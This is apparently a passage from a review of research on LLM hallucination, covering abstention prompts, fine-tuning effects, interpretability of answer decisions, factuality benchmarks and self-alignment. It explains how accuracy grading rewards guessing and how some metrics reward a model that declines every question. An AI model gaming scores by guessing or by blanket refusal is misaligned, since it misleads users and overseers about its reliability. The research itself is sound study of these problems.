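In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that asks a model for its confidence, states the points for each outcome and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 70%. Whenever the model abstained, they asked it again for its best guess to see whether it had been right to abstain.

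On PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts, the prompt worked reasonably well. Given only the question, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the time, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% of the time, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had a much less predictable effect. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and the small model Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

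In a separate test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so that answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only above about 99.4% confidence. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points, that share fell to 28.5%. But with 40 points for abstaining and 1 for being right, the model should never have answered, and it still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it could produce. The announced points influence the model, but it isn't calculating an expected score from them.

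Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. The main test used 12 saved versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) from different stages of post-training. Moon asked them 1,000 short factual questions under the rule from the *Nature* paper, and also repeated half of the questions with an added instruction to reply only with the answer or "I abstain".

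At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. Up to 40% of the questions got such decisions.

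Moon tested whether these models fail to follow the rule because of poor estimates of how likely they are to be right. The prompt gave a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked the model to give the answer or abstain under the stated rule. On average, the models still came close to ignoring the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. A gradual response to the threshold would also score well below 1, but hardly as low as 0.037.

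These models are small, and the four families share some training data and methods, so the result may not hold for larger models. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, none of the four finished models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the models in the *Nature* experiment generally did. Larger models aren't reliable either. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever its confidence was above 10%.

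A high abstention rate under an open rubric is therefore weak evidence that a model adjusts its answers to the stakes. A more informative test is to vary the threshold on the same questions and check which ones the model stops answering.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Post-training can also teach a model to hallucinate. People who write fine-tuning examples may include facts that the model hasn't learned. Training on these examples teaches the model to state things it has no basis for, and it may learn from this to answer questions whether or not it has the relevant information.

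In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 on factual questions and varied the share that the model couldn't answer correctly beforehand. The model learned these new facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on questions it could answer correctly before fine-tuning.

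According to the summary by Kalai and colleagues, fine-tuning on new information can first lower the hallucination rate and later raise it. The model learns unfamiliar examples more slowly than familiar ones, which would explain this order. If so, an easy remedy would be to stop training early or leave out the unfamiliar examples. However, Gekhman and colleagues classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it when asked. Calderon and colleagues describe stored facts that models can't recall, so some of the facts classed as unknown may already have been in the weights.

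Later evidence suggests that unfamiliar facts aren't the only problem in post-training. Moon compared models after fine-tuning on examples with the same models after the next stage, preference optimisation, which trains them on preference pairs. Between the two stages, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions (the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of right answers) rose by about 9 percentage points. Moon compared finished training runs and didn't run a controlled experiment, so we can't tell from this result which part of the later stage was responsible.

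Fine-tuning can instead teach models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, and Moon cites several studies that did this. When the model can't answer a question, their training examples give "I don't know" as the response, whereas other fine-tuning supplies the missing fact.

### The internal decision to answer

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also looked inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the activity that determines whether it answers. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation made of "features", internal signals that are easier for a person to interpret, and traced which features influenced which during a single answer. They then checked the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

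Researchers found that the model declined to answer by default. Features linked to being unable to answer were active unless features linked to familiar people and things suppressed them. A question about which sport Michael Jordan plays activated the familiar-name features, and the model answered basketball. When the question was about "Michael Batkin", an invented name, the default features were not suppressed and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

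This plausibly explains one kind of hallucination. The model recognises a name, which switches off the default, but it lacks the particular fact requested. A completely unknown name would be less likely to produce a false answer because it would leave the default on. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, the model named a famous one that he didn't write.

The interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the answer. But they were done on one model with a few prompts, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't infer from them what share of hallucinations begin this way. Moon describes similar evidence from Kumaran and colleagues, who found that a model's confidence predicts whether it abstains, and that in one model it causes the abstention.

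### Testing the explanations

The incentive account claims that guessing raises accuracy scores and that these scores are why current models guess. The first claim follows from the proof, and the SimpleQA results show it in practice. The second is much harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods by their effect on benchmark scores, which seems likely, but their experiment doesn't train any models. It shows which method a given benchmark would favour, but not whether changing the benchmark would change what developers build.

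A proper test would train two copies of a model identically but select one for accuracy and the other for a score that penalizes wrong answers. The account predicts that the second would guess less. The closest evidence here is a study by Mohamadi and colleagues that Moon cites. Models each trained for one fixed penalty did well at high penalties, while a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly. This supports the idea that penalties in training can change how often a model guesses, but it doesn't show that leaderboards caused the guessing. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample to the leaderboard explanation, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained far more than o4-mini and scored lower on accuracy.

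The fine-tuning account predicts that errors rise with the number of unfamiliar facts a model learns, regardless of how the answers are graded. Gekhman and colleagues varied that number directly, so this account has the best causal evidence of the three. How much the effect matters today is less clear, because its size depends on how many unfamiliar facts developers include in post-training, and they rarely publish that data.

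If Anthropic's account is right, false answers should be most common when a question asks for an obscure detail about a familiar name. Changing the right features inside the model should also make it decline a question it would have answered, or answer one it would have declined. The researchers confirmed the second prediction on individual prompts. Testing the first would require a large set of questions sorted separately by how familiar the name and the fact are to the model.

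All three accounts could be true at once. For instance, grading by accuracy might be why training leaves models too ready to answer whenever a name looks familiar. But the accounts suggest different remedies, and Moon's result with the stated probabilities is a reason for caution about one of them, improving confidence estimates. If a model doesn't act on its chance of being right even when the prompt states it, better estimates alone won't stop it from guessing.

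## How factual accuracy is measured

The simplest way to measure factual accuracy is to ask a model short questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Long answers are harder to score because a paragraph can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Researchers usually split such an answer into separate claims and check each one.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, the OpenAI test behind several results in the previous sections. Human trainers wrote its 4,326 questions. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time and that a web page supported. "Where was the treaty signed?" would break the single-answer rule, because the answer could be a city or a building. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the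 first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

OpenAI also made the questions difficult on purpose. The trainers saw four answers from OpenAI's models to each draft question, and if all four were right, they had to write a different question. So a score of 60% on SimpleQA doesn't mean that a model gets 40% of everyday questions wrong. After the startup Oumi used SimpleQA to test the AI-written summaries in Google Search, a Google spokesperson objected that the questions don't reflect what people search for and that the benchmark contains incorrect information, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

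To grade an answer, a language model compares it with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and an F-score that combines the two as a harmonic mean. The F-score simplifies to:

F = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

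Suppose a model guesses at a question it would otherwise have declined, with probability p of being right. On average, the guess adds 2p to the numerator of the F-score formula and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is greater than half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 0.4 gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. The F-score therefore discourages only guesses that are unlikely to be right, and the threshold is lowest for the weakest models. Wei and colleagues also suggested subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer, which avoids this problem.

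In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) corrected the SimpleQA question set. They cut it to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and kinds of answer, and resolving cases where sources disagreed. They also accept a range for numerical answers, since sources may round the same figure differently. They instruct the grading model to require a direct answer, so that the model being tested can't earn a point by listing several candidates in a long reply.

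When SimpleQA Verified was released, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on it, 55.6%. Removing faulty questions made it a better test than the original for comparing strong models, but it has more sampling error because it has only 1,000 questions. For a model with 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points on the original set.

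### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the test from Artificial Analysis, covers professional knowledge, while SimpleQA leans towards trivia. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

A language-model agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests memory of one page rather than knowledge of the language. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final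 set was hard enough.

The models get no documents or web access, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then labels each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heat content of a type of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

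The headline result is a net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds (the one-point penalty discussed in the previous section), and partial answers and abstentions count as zero. A score of 0 means that right and wrong answers are equally common, so a model with that score may still answer many questions correctly.

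Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the hallucination rate explained earlier, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.

### Scores from November 2025 to November 2026

When Jackson and colleagues published their results in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models scored above zero. A year later the leading score was 54.

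The table compares some prominent models from that period. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other published figures for the same model. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, November 2025 | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
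| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, November 2025 | 53% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | v1, April 2026 | 57% | 86% | about 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1, November 2026 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | v1.1, November 2026 | about 48% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | v1.1, November 2026 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1, November 2026 | 58% | 11% | 54 |

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in November 2025 because of its accuracy, which was 14 percentage points higher than that of the previous most accurate models. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer, was 88%, the same as its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Some models had lower rates in 2026. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points below Gemini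 3's, and an earlier copy of the leaderboard lists xAI's Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate at the time, 17%. The two Gemini 4 models have even lower rates.

Scores from before and after October 2026 are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the test with version 1.1 that month. The company removed questions that it had already published or that had become too easy to distinguish between models. It also added new questions and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. According to its methodology page, the test now has 3,000 questions, half the original number.

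Models scored 2 points lower on average on the new version, but the median drop was 0.6, which suggests that most models' scores barely changed while a few fell considerably. A drop between versions is therefore weak evidence that a model got worse. The rise from 13 to 54 is far too large for the change of questions to explain, especially since the new set is slightly harder.

Two models in the table have the same net score but differ widely in how often they are right and wrong. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and gives partial answers or none to the other 10. Gemini 4 Argon gets about 48 right and 2 wrong, and gives partial answers or none to about 50. Fable has the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. High accuracy and a high hallucination rate can go together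 because a model that knows more answers can still guess at most of the ones it doesn't know.

Whether Fable or Argon is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Fable leads by 68 to 48 with no penalty, and the two tie at a penalty of one point per error. With the three-point penalty that corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold, Fable would drop to 2 and Argon to 42, assuming neither changed its behaviour. Someone who can easily check every answer may prefer Fable, but someone who will act on the answers unchecked should prefer Argon.

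Press reports have confused these measures. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a rate of 4.2% on version 1.1 and calls it the lowest of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. But Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Carbon at 11% with high reasoning, up from 4% for Argon. Argon also passes the 45% mark, so the 4.2% is most likely Argon's rate. Voss doesn't name the reasoning setting, so the figure might instead come from a different one. It might also come from a different denominator, since Carbon answers between 4% and 5% of all questions incorrectly.

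Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) similarly calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Carbon leads on net score and Argon has the lower hallucination rate. Carbon gives fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, and its net score is only 54 mainly because it leaves about 37 without a full answer. The article treats this score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, which is too simple because a model that answered everything, with 77 right and 23 wrong, would also score 54 and be much less trustworthy.

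These standings come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in early November 2026 and may already be out of date. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 has passed Carbon on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience makes up only 15% of that index, so the overall ranking doesn't show which of the two leads on factual recall.

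### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer, so Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed *FActScore*, which checks each fact in a text against a trusted source. They asked models to write biographies, then scored each one against Wikipedia in three steps.

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each stating one piece of information.
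2. For each claim, software finds relevant passages in the person's Wikipedia article, and a language model judges whether they support the claim.
3. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and both were in physics. The last is false because her second prize was in chemistry. Three of the four claims are correct, so the sentence scores 75%. A single verdict on the whole sentence would have hidden the three correct claims.

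Min and colleagues first had people check the claims in AI-written biographies. The checkers found support for 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 71% of those in biographies by Perplexity AI, which searched the web. Errors were more common in biographies of obscure people and towards the end of a text. The automated version came within 2 percentage points of the human scores, and the researchers used it on 6,500 more biographies. They estimated that having people check these would have cost $26,000.

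Wikipedia works well for checking claims about people who have an article there, and less well for everything else. A true claim that Wikipedia omits counts as unsupported, just as a false one does. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, replaced Wikipedia with web search. They also used GPT-4 to write LongFact, a broader set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Each prompt asks for a detailed account of a concept or a particular object, such as a person, place or event.

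Their checking method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), adds two steps between splitting the text and looking up the claims. A language model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example changing "She moved there in 1891" to "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891". The model then discards claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results and writes another query if it needs more evidence. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

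Wei, Yang and colleagues compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72% of them. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the annotators, it was right on about 93% of all the claims. That is an upper estimate, because both can make the same mistake, for example when a false claim appears on many websites. SAFE cost about one-twentieth as much as the human annotators.

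Splitting a text into claims causes errors of its own. The number of claims depends on how finely the model divides the text. "Born in Warsaw in 1867" can count as one claim or two. If the same answer also contains one other true claim and one false claim, it scores 67% under the first division and 75% under the second.

Rewriting a claim to make it clear can change its meaning. If a text mentions two sisters and then says "she" won a prize, the rewriting model may name the wrong sister and turn a true claim into a false one, or the reverse. Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a related problem in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. A model may combine the lives of two people with the same name into a biography of someone who never existed. Claim-by-claim checking still gives the biography a high score because each claim is true of one of the two people.

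### Short answers score too well

FActScore's basic formula measures only precision, the share of the claims made that are supported. A model can raise its precision just by writing less, because the first facts that come to mind about a person are usually the safest. Suppose that a model can answer the same question at three lengths:

| Answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
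|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Medium | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| Short | 5 | 0 | 100% |

Precision rises from 80% to 100% although the model has learned nothing. The short answer omits the long answer's six unsupported claims, but also 19 supported ones. A developer who trained a model for precision alone could end up with one that writes only two safe sentences on any topic.

Min and colleagues' software includes a penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims, but this doesn't affect the difference between 16 claims and 30. Wei, Yang and colleagues instead measure recall as well. True recall would be the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes, which nobody can count for an open question. They therefore choose a number K of supported claims that a reader would want, and calculate:

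recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The next table applies the formula to the same three answers for three values of K.

| Answer | F1 at 5 | F1 at 20 | F1 at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Short | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

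For a reader who wants 20 facts, the long answer is now the best, narrowly ahead of the medium one, though the short answer is still the best if five facts are enough. The correction removes the automatic advantage of brevity, but the choice of K can reverse the ranking. Wei, Yang and colleagues reported results for K = 64 and K = 178, the median and maximum numbers of facts in the answers they tested. Both values favour long answers, which suits a benchmark that asks for detail but not an assistant whose users mostly want a paragraph.

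F1 at K also gives every claim equal weight. A wrong dose lowers the score as much as a wrong publication year, and a model can raise the score by adding obvious facts, such as that a physicist worked in physics.

### The FACTS suite

A model can be strong at recalling facts and weak at using documents, so a single test may give a misleading picture. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite*, which the company released with the data science platform Kaggle in December 2025, has four parts and averages their scores:

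- **Parametric** asks factual questions that the model must answer from its weights. All of the answers are in Wikipedia.
- **Search** gives every model the same web search tool and asks questions that often require it to find several facts in sequence.
- **Multimodal** asks questions about images, which the model has to answer with accurate text.
- **Grounding** supplies a document and checks whether the answer stays within it. This part measures faithfulness errors, and the other three mainly measure factual accuracy.

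At launch, Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 68.8%. It scored 83.8% on Search, 76.4% on Parametric, 69.0% on Grounding and 46.1% on Multimodal. No model averaged above 70%. These results predate the Gemini 4 and Claude 5 models, so they are better evidence of how hard the four tasks are than of how well the models of late 2026 perform. They also come from the company whose model finished first, although part of each question set is private and Kaggle manages the leaderboard.

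Gemini 3 Pro's scores varied widely across the parts that make up the average, and were highest when it could search and lowest with images. It failed about three times in ten on Grounding, even with the right document in its prompt. A long answer fails Grounding if it contains a single unsupported claim, which makes this part much stricter than FActScore. If each claim in a ten-claim answer had an independent 97% chance of being supported, the whole answer would pass only 74% of the time.

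Accuracy can vary as much between tests as between models. Without web search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% of questions correctly on FACTS Parametric, 71% on SimpleQA in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, and 53% on AA-Omniscience. The tests had different questions and different instructions about when to answer. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the test.

A low error rate on one kind of test may not carry over to another. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says Carbon makes fewer unsupported claims than Argon, but Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is nearly three times as high. Both can be true because a model may stick more closely to its evidence when it has some but guess more often when it has none. Accuracy in single replies may also be a poor guide to accuracy in long conversations, which a newer test called HalluHard covers.

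### Wrong reference answers and unreliable graders

Every test depends on its reference answers being right. To check SimpleQA, OpenAI had a third trainer answer a random sample of 1,000 questions. After examining the answers that didn't match the reference answers, Wei, Karina and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong or disputable.

A 3% error rate in the reference answers made little difference when the best models got fewer than half of the questions right, but it matters much more now. When Oumi tested Google's search summaries with Gemini 3, they were correct on 91% of SimpleQA questions. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, up to a third of the summaries marked wrong could be correct. A score above 97% would be suspicious, because the model would probably be reproducing some of the wrong reference answers.

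Oumi's study had a second source of error because Oumi used its own AI model, HallOumi, to check the answers. Nearly all the tests described here rely on AI graders, since few researchers can afford to have people read thousands of replies. Grading a short answer against a reference is fairly easy. For the first version of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues compared several models with human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades matched the human ones most closely. Ten repeated runs on a sample of models also gave almost identical net scores. These stable scores could still be wrong, because a grader can make the same mistake every time.

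A grader may also give higher scores to answers from its own family of models. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to reduce this bias in another of its tests, which compares whole pieces of office work. The risk is smaller with AA-Omniscience, where the grader is given a reference answer and most answers are a name, a date or a number. The risk is larger with long answers, where the grader has to interpret the evidence.

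Grader errors also matter more as models improve. Imagine a grader that catches 90% of unsupported claims but wrongly rejects 5% of supported ones, and give it 1,000 claims from two models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are really unsupported | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, the grader rejects | 90 | 18 |
| Supported claims that the grader rejects | 45 | 49 |
| True precision | 90% | 98% |
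| Measured precision | 86.5% | 93.3% |

The grader still ranks the two models correctly, but nearly three-quarters of the "errors" it reports for the stronger model are true statements. Using such a grader to choose training examples for a good model would mostly teach it to avoid true statements. Having a person read a sample of the rejected claims would reveal the problem with little effort.

### Leaked questions

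Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training text of later models. A model may then recall the answer to the test question without knowing the fact in any other form. SimpleQA has been public since October 2024, and its short questions are easy to copy.

The usual defence against leaks is to keep some of the questions private. Artificial Analysis removed the published questions from AA-Omniscience and released a separate public sample for version 1.1. Across the 86 models it had tested by then, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public ones. The company had only just released the sample and had adjusted it to match the private questions, so this result isn't evidence that leaks are rare. The comparison will be more useful as a baseline, because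 a model that later does much better on the public questions has probably seen them.

Outsiders can't check the reference answers to private questions. They have to trust the company that publishes the leaderboard, or judge its standards from the public sample.

### Scores that reward refusal

Right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess, as the previous section explained. Some newer scores have the opposite fault and encourage models to decline questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in November 2025. They considered this a minor problem because no real model came close to declining everything. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

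The hallucination rate is easier to exploit, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. An older copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard ranks the very small model MiniCPM5-1B first on this measure, at 1%. A model of that size can't know much about 42 professional topics, so it presumably declined nearly all the questions.

The overall Intelligence Index now has this weakness too. AA-Omniscience supplies 15 of its 100 points, 10 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination, which is calculated as 1 minus the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would get all 5 of those points. GPT-5's results from November 2025 would earn 4.85 points, 3.9 for accuracy and 0.95 for avoiding hallucination. GPT-5 would therefore score slightly lower than a model that never answered, even though it answered 39% of hard professional questions correctly. The net score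 also ranks GPT-5 lower, but the reason is clearer, since GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than right ones.

A model can similarly raise its score on long answers by declining prompts, since FActScore leaves those prompts out. FACTS Grounding guards against this. Before checking whether the document supports an answer, its judges decide whether the answer addresses the user's request, and they reject an evasive reply at that stage even if it is accurate.

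Another approach is to ask questions that a model has good reason not to answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 such questions in four equal groups: invented people and things, events after the model's training ended, extremely obscure facts, and details missing from a document in the prompt. They label each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, a confident right answer or a confident wrong one, and produce three scores:

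- restraint: the share of replies that are abstentions or hedged answers
- hallucination resistance: 1 minus the share of confident wrong answers
- calibration: how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives an unhedged answer

The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models, although nearly all of them did almost perfectly when given a document that contained the answer. The differences are therefore due to how the models respond when the information is missing, rather than how well they read.

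Şenol and colleagues point out that the first two scores overlap, because they differ only by the share of confident right answers. A model that declines every question gets full marks on both. Confident right answers even lower the restraint score. A model that correctly and confidently answered all 750 obscure questions and declined the rest would score 0.75, less than a model that knew none of the answers and said so.

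The calibration score is harder to raise by refusing, because it is calculated only from the questions a model answered. Across the 14 models, it did not reliably rise or fall with how often a model declined to answer. A model that often declines may therefore be no better than others at judging the answers it does give, although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate connection.

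## Training a model on its own answers to use what it knows

A language model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. When asked who finally subdues King Huangmei in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, the model Baichuan1 normally gives the wrong answer, Sun Wukong, the Monkey King. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the model's output more varied and asked again. It gave more wrong answers, but also the right one, the Maitreya Buddha.

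The same thing happened across large sets of questions. Given eight varied attempts at each training question, Baichuan1 answered 65% of about 178,000 questions correctly at least once. Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba, did so for 70% of 24,000. On separate test questions, Baichuan1's usual answers were right only 48% of the time, and Qwen2-7B's only 56%. These gaps are approximate because the training and test questions aren't equally hard, but they resemble the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured.

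Self-alignment tries to narrow the gap by training a model towards its better answers. To identify those answers, researchers have used both the model's own judgement and a list of reference answers.

### The model as its own judge

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, had the model judge itself. For biographies, their method has three steps:

1. The model writes several biographies of the same person.
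2. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, splits each biography into atomic claims and writes a question for each claim. The original model sees the question and the claim, then chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the biography's score.
3. The highest-scoring biographies become the preferred answers. Software combines each of them with each of the others to form preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked as better) and leaves out ties. If the top three of ten biographies are preferred, this gives up to 3 × 7 = 21 pairs.

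The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method explained below.

At first the model judged its own answers poorly because it was too confident that they were true. Zhang, Peng and colleagues improved its judgement with an extra training stage called self-knowledge tuning. They took about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tasks, had the model answer each one several times, and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then trained the model to label its right answers "True" and its wrong ones "False". They kept duplicate answers in the data so that answers the model gave often would count for more.

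A test of the judge measured how often it scored a right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance. For LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, tuning raised this rate from 80% to 85% on common-sense questions and from 60% to 67% on exam questions. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the rate rose from 51% to 59%, so even the tuned judge preferred the wrong answer in about four out of ten comparisons.

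The table gives the results of the whole method for LLaMA2-7B, with and without the tuning.

| | Before training | Untuned judge | Tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 28.9% | 43.2% | 44.1% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers both true and informative | 39.0% | 41.1% | 53.4% |
| Biographies, FActScore | 40.5% | 42.7% | 46.5% |
| True claims per biography | 8.8 | 8.5 | 12.1 |
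| False claims per biography | 12.7 | 11.2 | 14.4 |

With the tuned judge, a larger share of the claims in each biography was true, but the biographies also became longer, so the average one contained about two more false claims than before. False claims from the older LLaMA-7B instead fell from 16.9 to 13.5 per biography.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues say the method relies only on the model's internal knowledge. This is true of the judging, but the tuning used known correct answers, and without the tuning most of the improvement in written answers disappeared. Both models had 7 billion parameters and were only pretrained, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer questions at all, which models trained as assistants can already do. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

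### How FactualBench was built

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues developed self-memory alignment, which checks the model's answers against a reference answer instead of relying on the model's own evaluation. They also used short questions instead of biographies, to avoid the problems of scoring long answers claim by claim. They renamed the method PKUE in the published version, *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization*, which appeared in November 2025.

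The method needs a large supply of questions with reliable answers, so they built FactualBench from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia:

1. They sampled millions of entries and kept the 89,658 with at least half a million views, since a model has probably met these subjects in pretraining.
2. They removed entries with descriptions shorter than 100 characters and cut longer descriptions to 800. This left 64,315 entries.
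3. GPT-4 read each description and wrote up to three questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. This produced 192,927 questions.
4. A classifier sorted the questions into 21 subject areas, including a catch-all group.
5. GPT-4 read the questions again without the descriptions and removed those that were unclear, had several answers or would go out of date. This left 181,176.

One question asks what year the first microwave quantum amplifier was made. The reference answer is 1954, and the three wrong answers are 1958, 1960 and 1962.

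In a check of 1,000 questions, about 86% were high quality. If the same share holds for the training set, about 25,000 of its 177,714 questions have a fault. The most harmful fault is a wrong reference answer, because the method then treats a true answer as the one to avoid. The researchers reserved 3,462 questions for testing and corrected the poor ones by hand or by rewriting. All the test questions come from entries that the training set doesn't use.

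Fourteen models scored between 39% and 76% on the test. GPT-4 got 66%, even though it had written the questions, because this time it had to answer without the encyclopedia text.

### From eight answers to training pairs

For each training question, the model gives eight answers at a high temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often. A grading model compares each answer with the reference answer. GPT-4 would have been slow and expensive for this, so a Qwen model graded Qwen2's answers and a Baichuan model graded Baichuan1's. Software then pairs each right answer with each wrong one and keeps up to eight random pairs per question.

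One question was which French football club won the Champions League in 1992/93. Qwen2 sometimes answered Marseille, which is right, and sometimes AC Milan or Ajax. If three of its eight answers were right and five wrong, there would be 3 × 5 = 15 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the method would keep eight of them. If all eight answers were right, or all were wrong, the question would produce no pairs.

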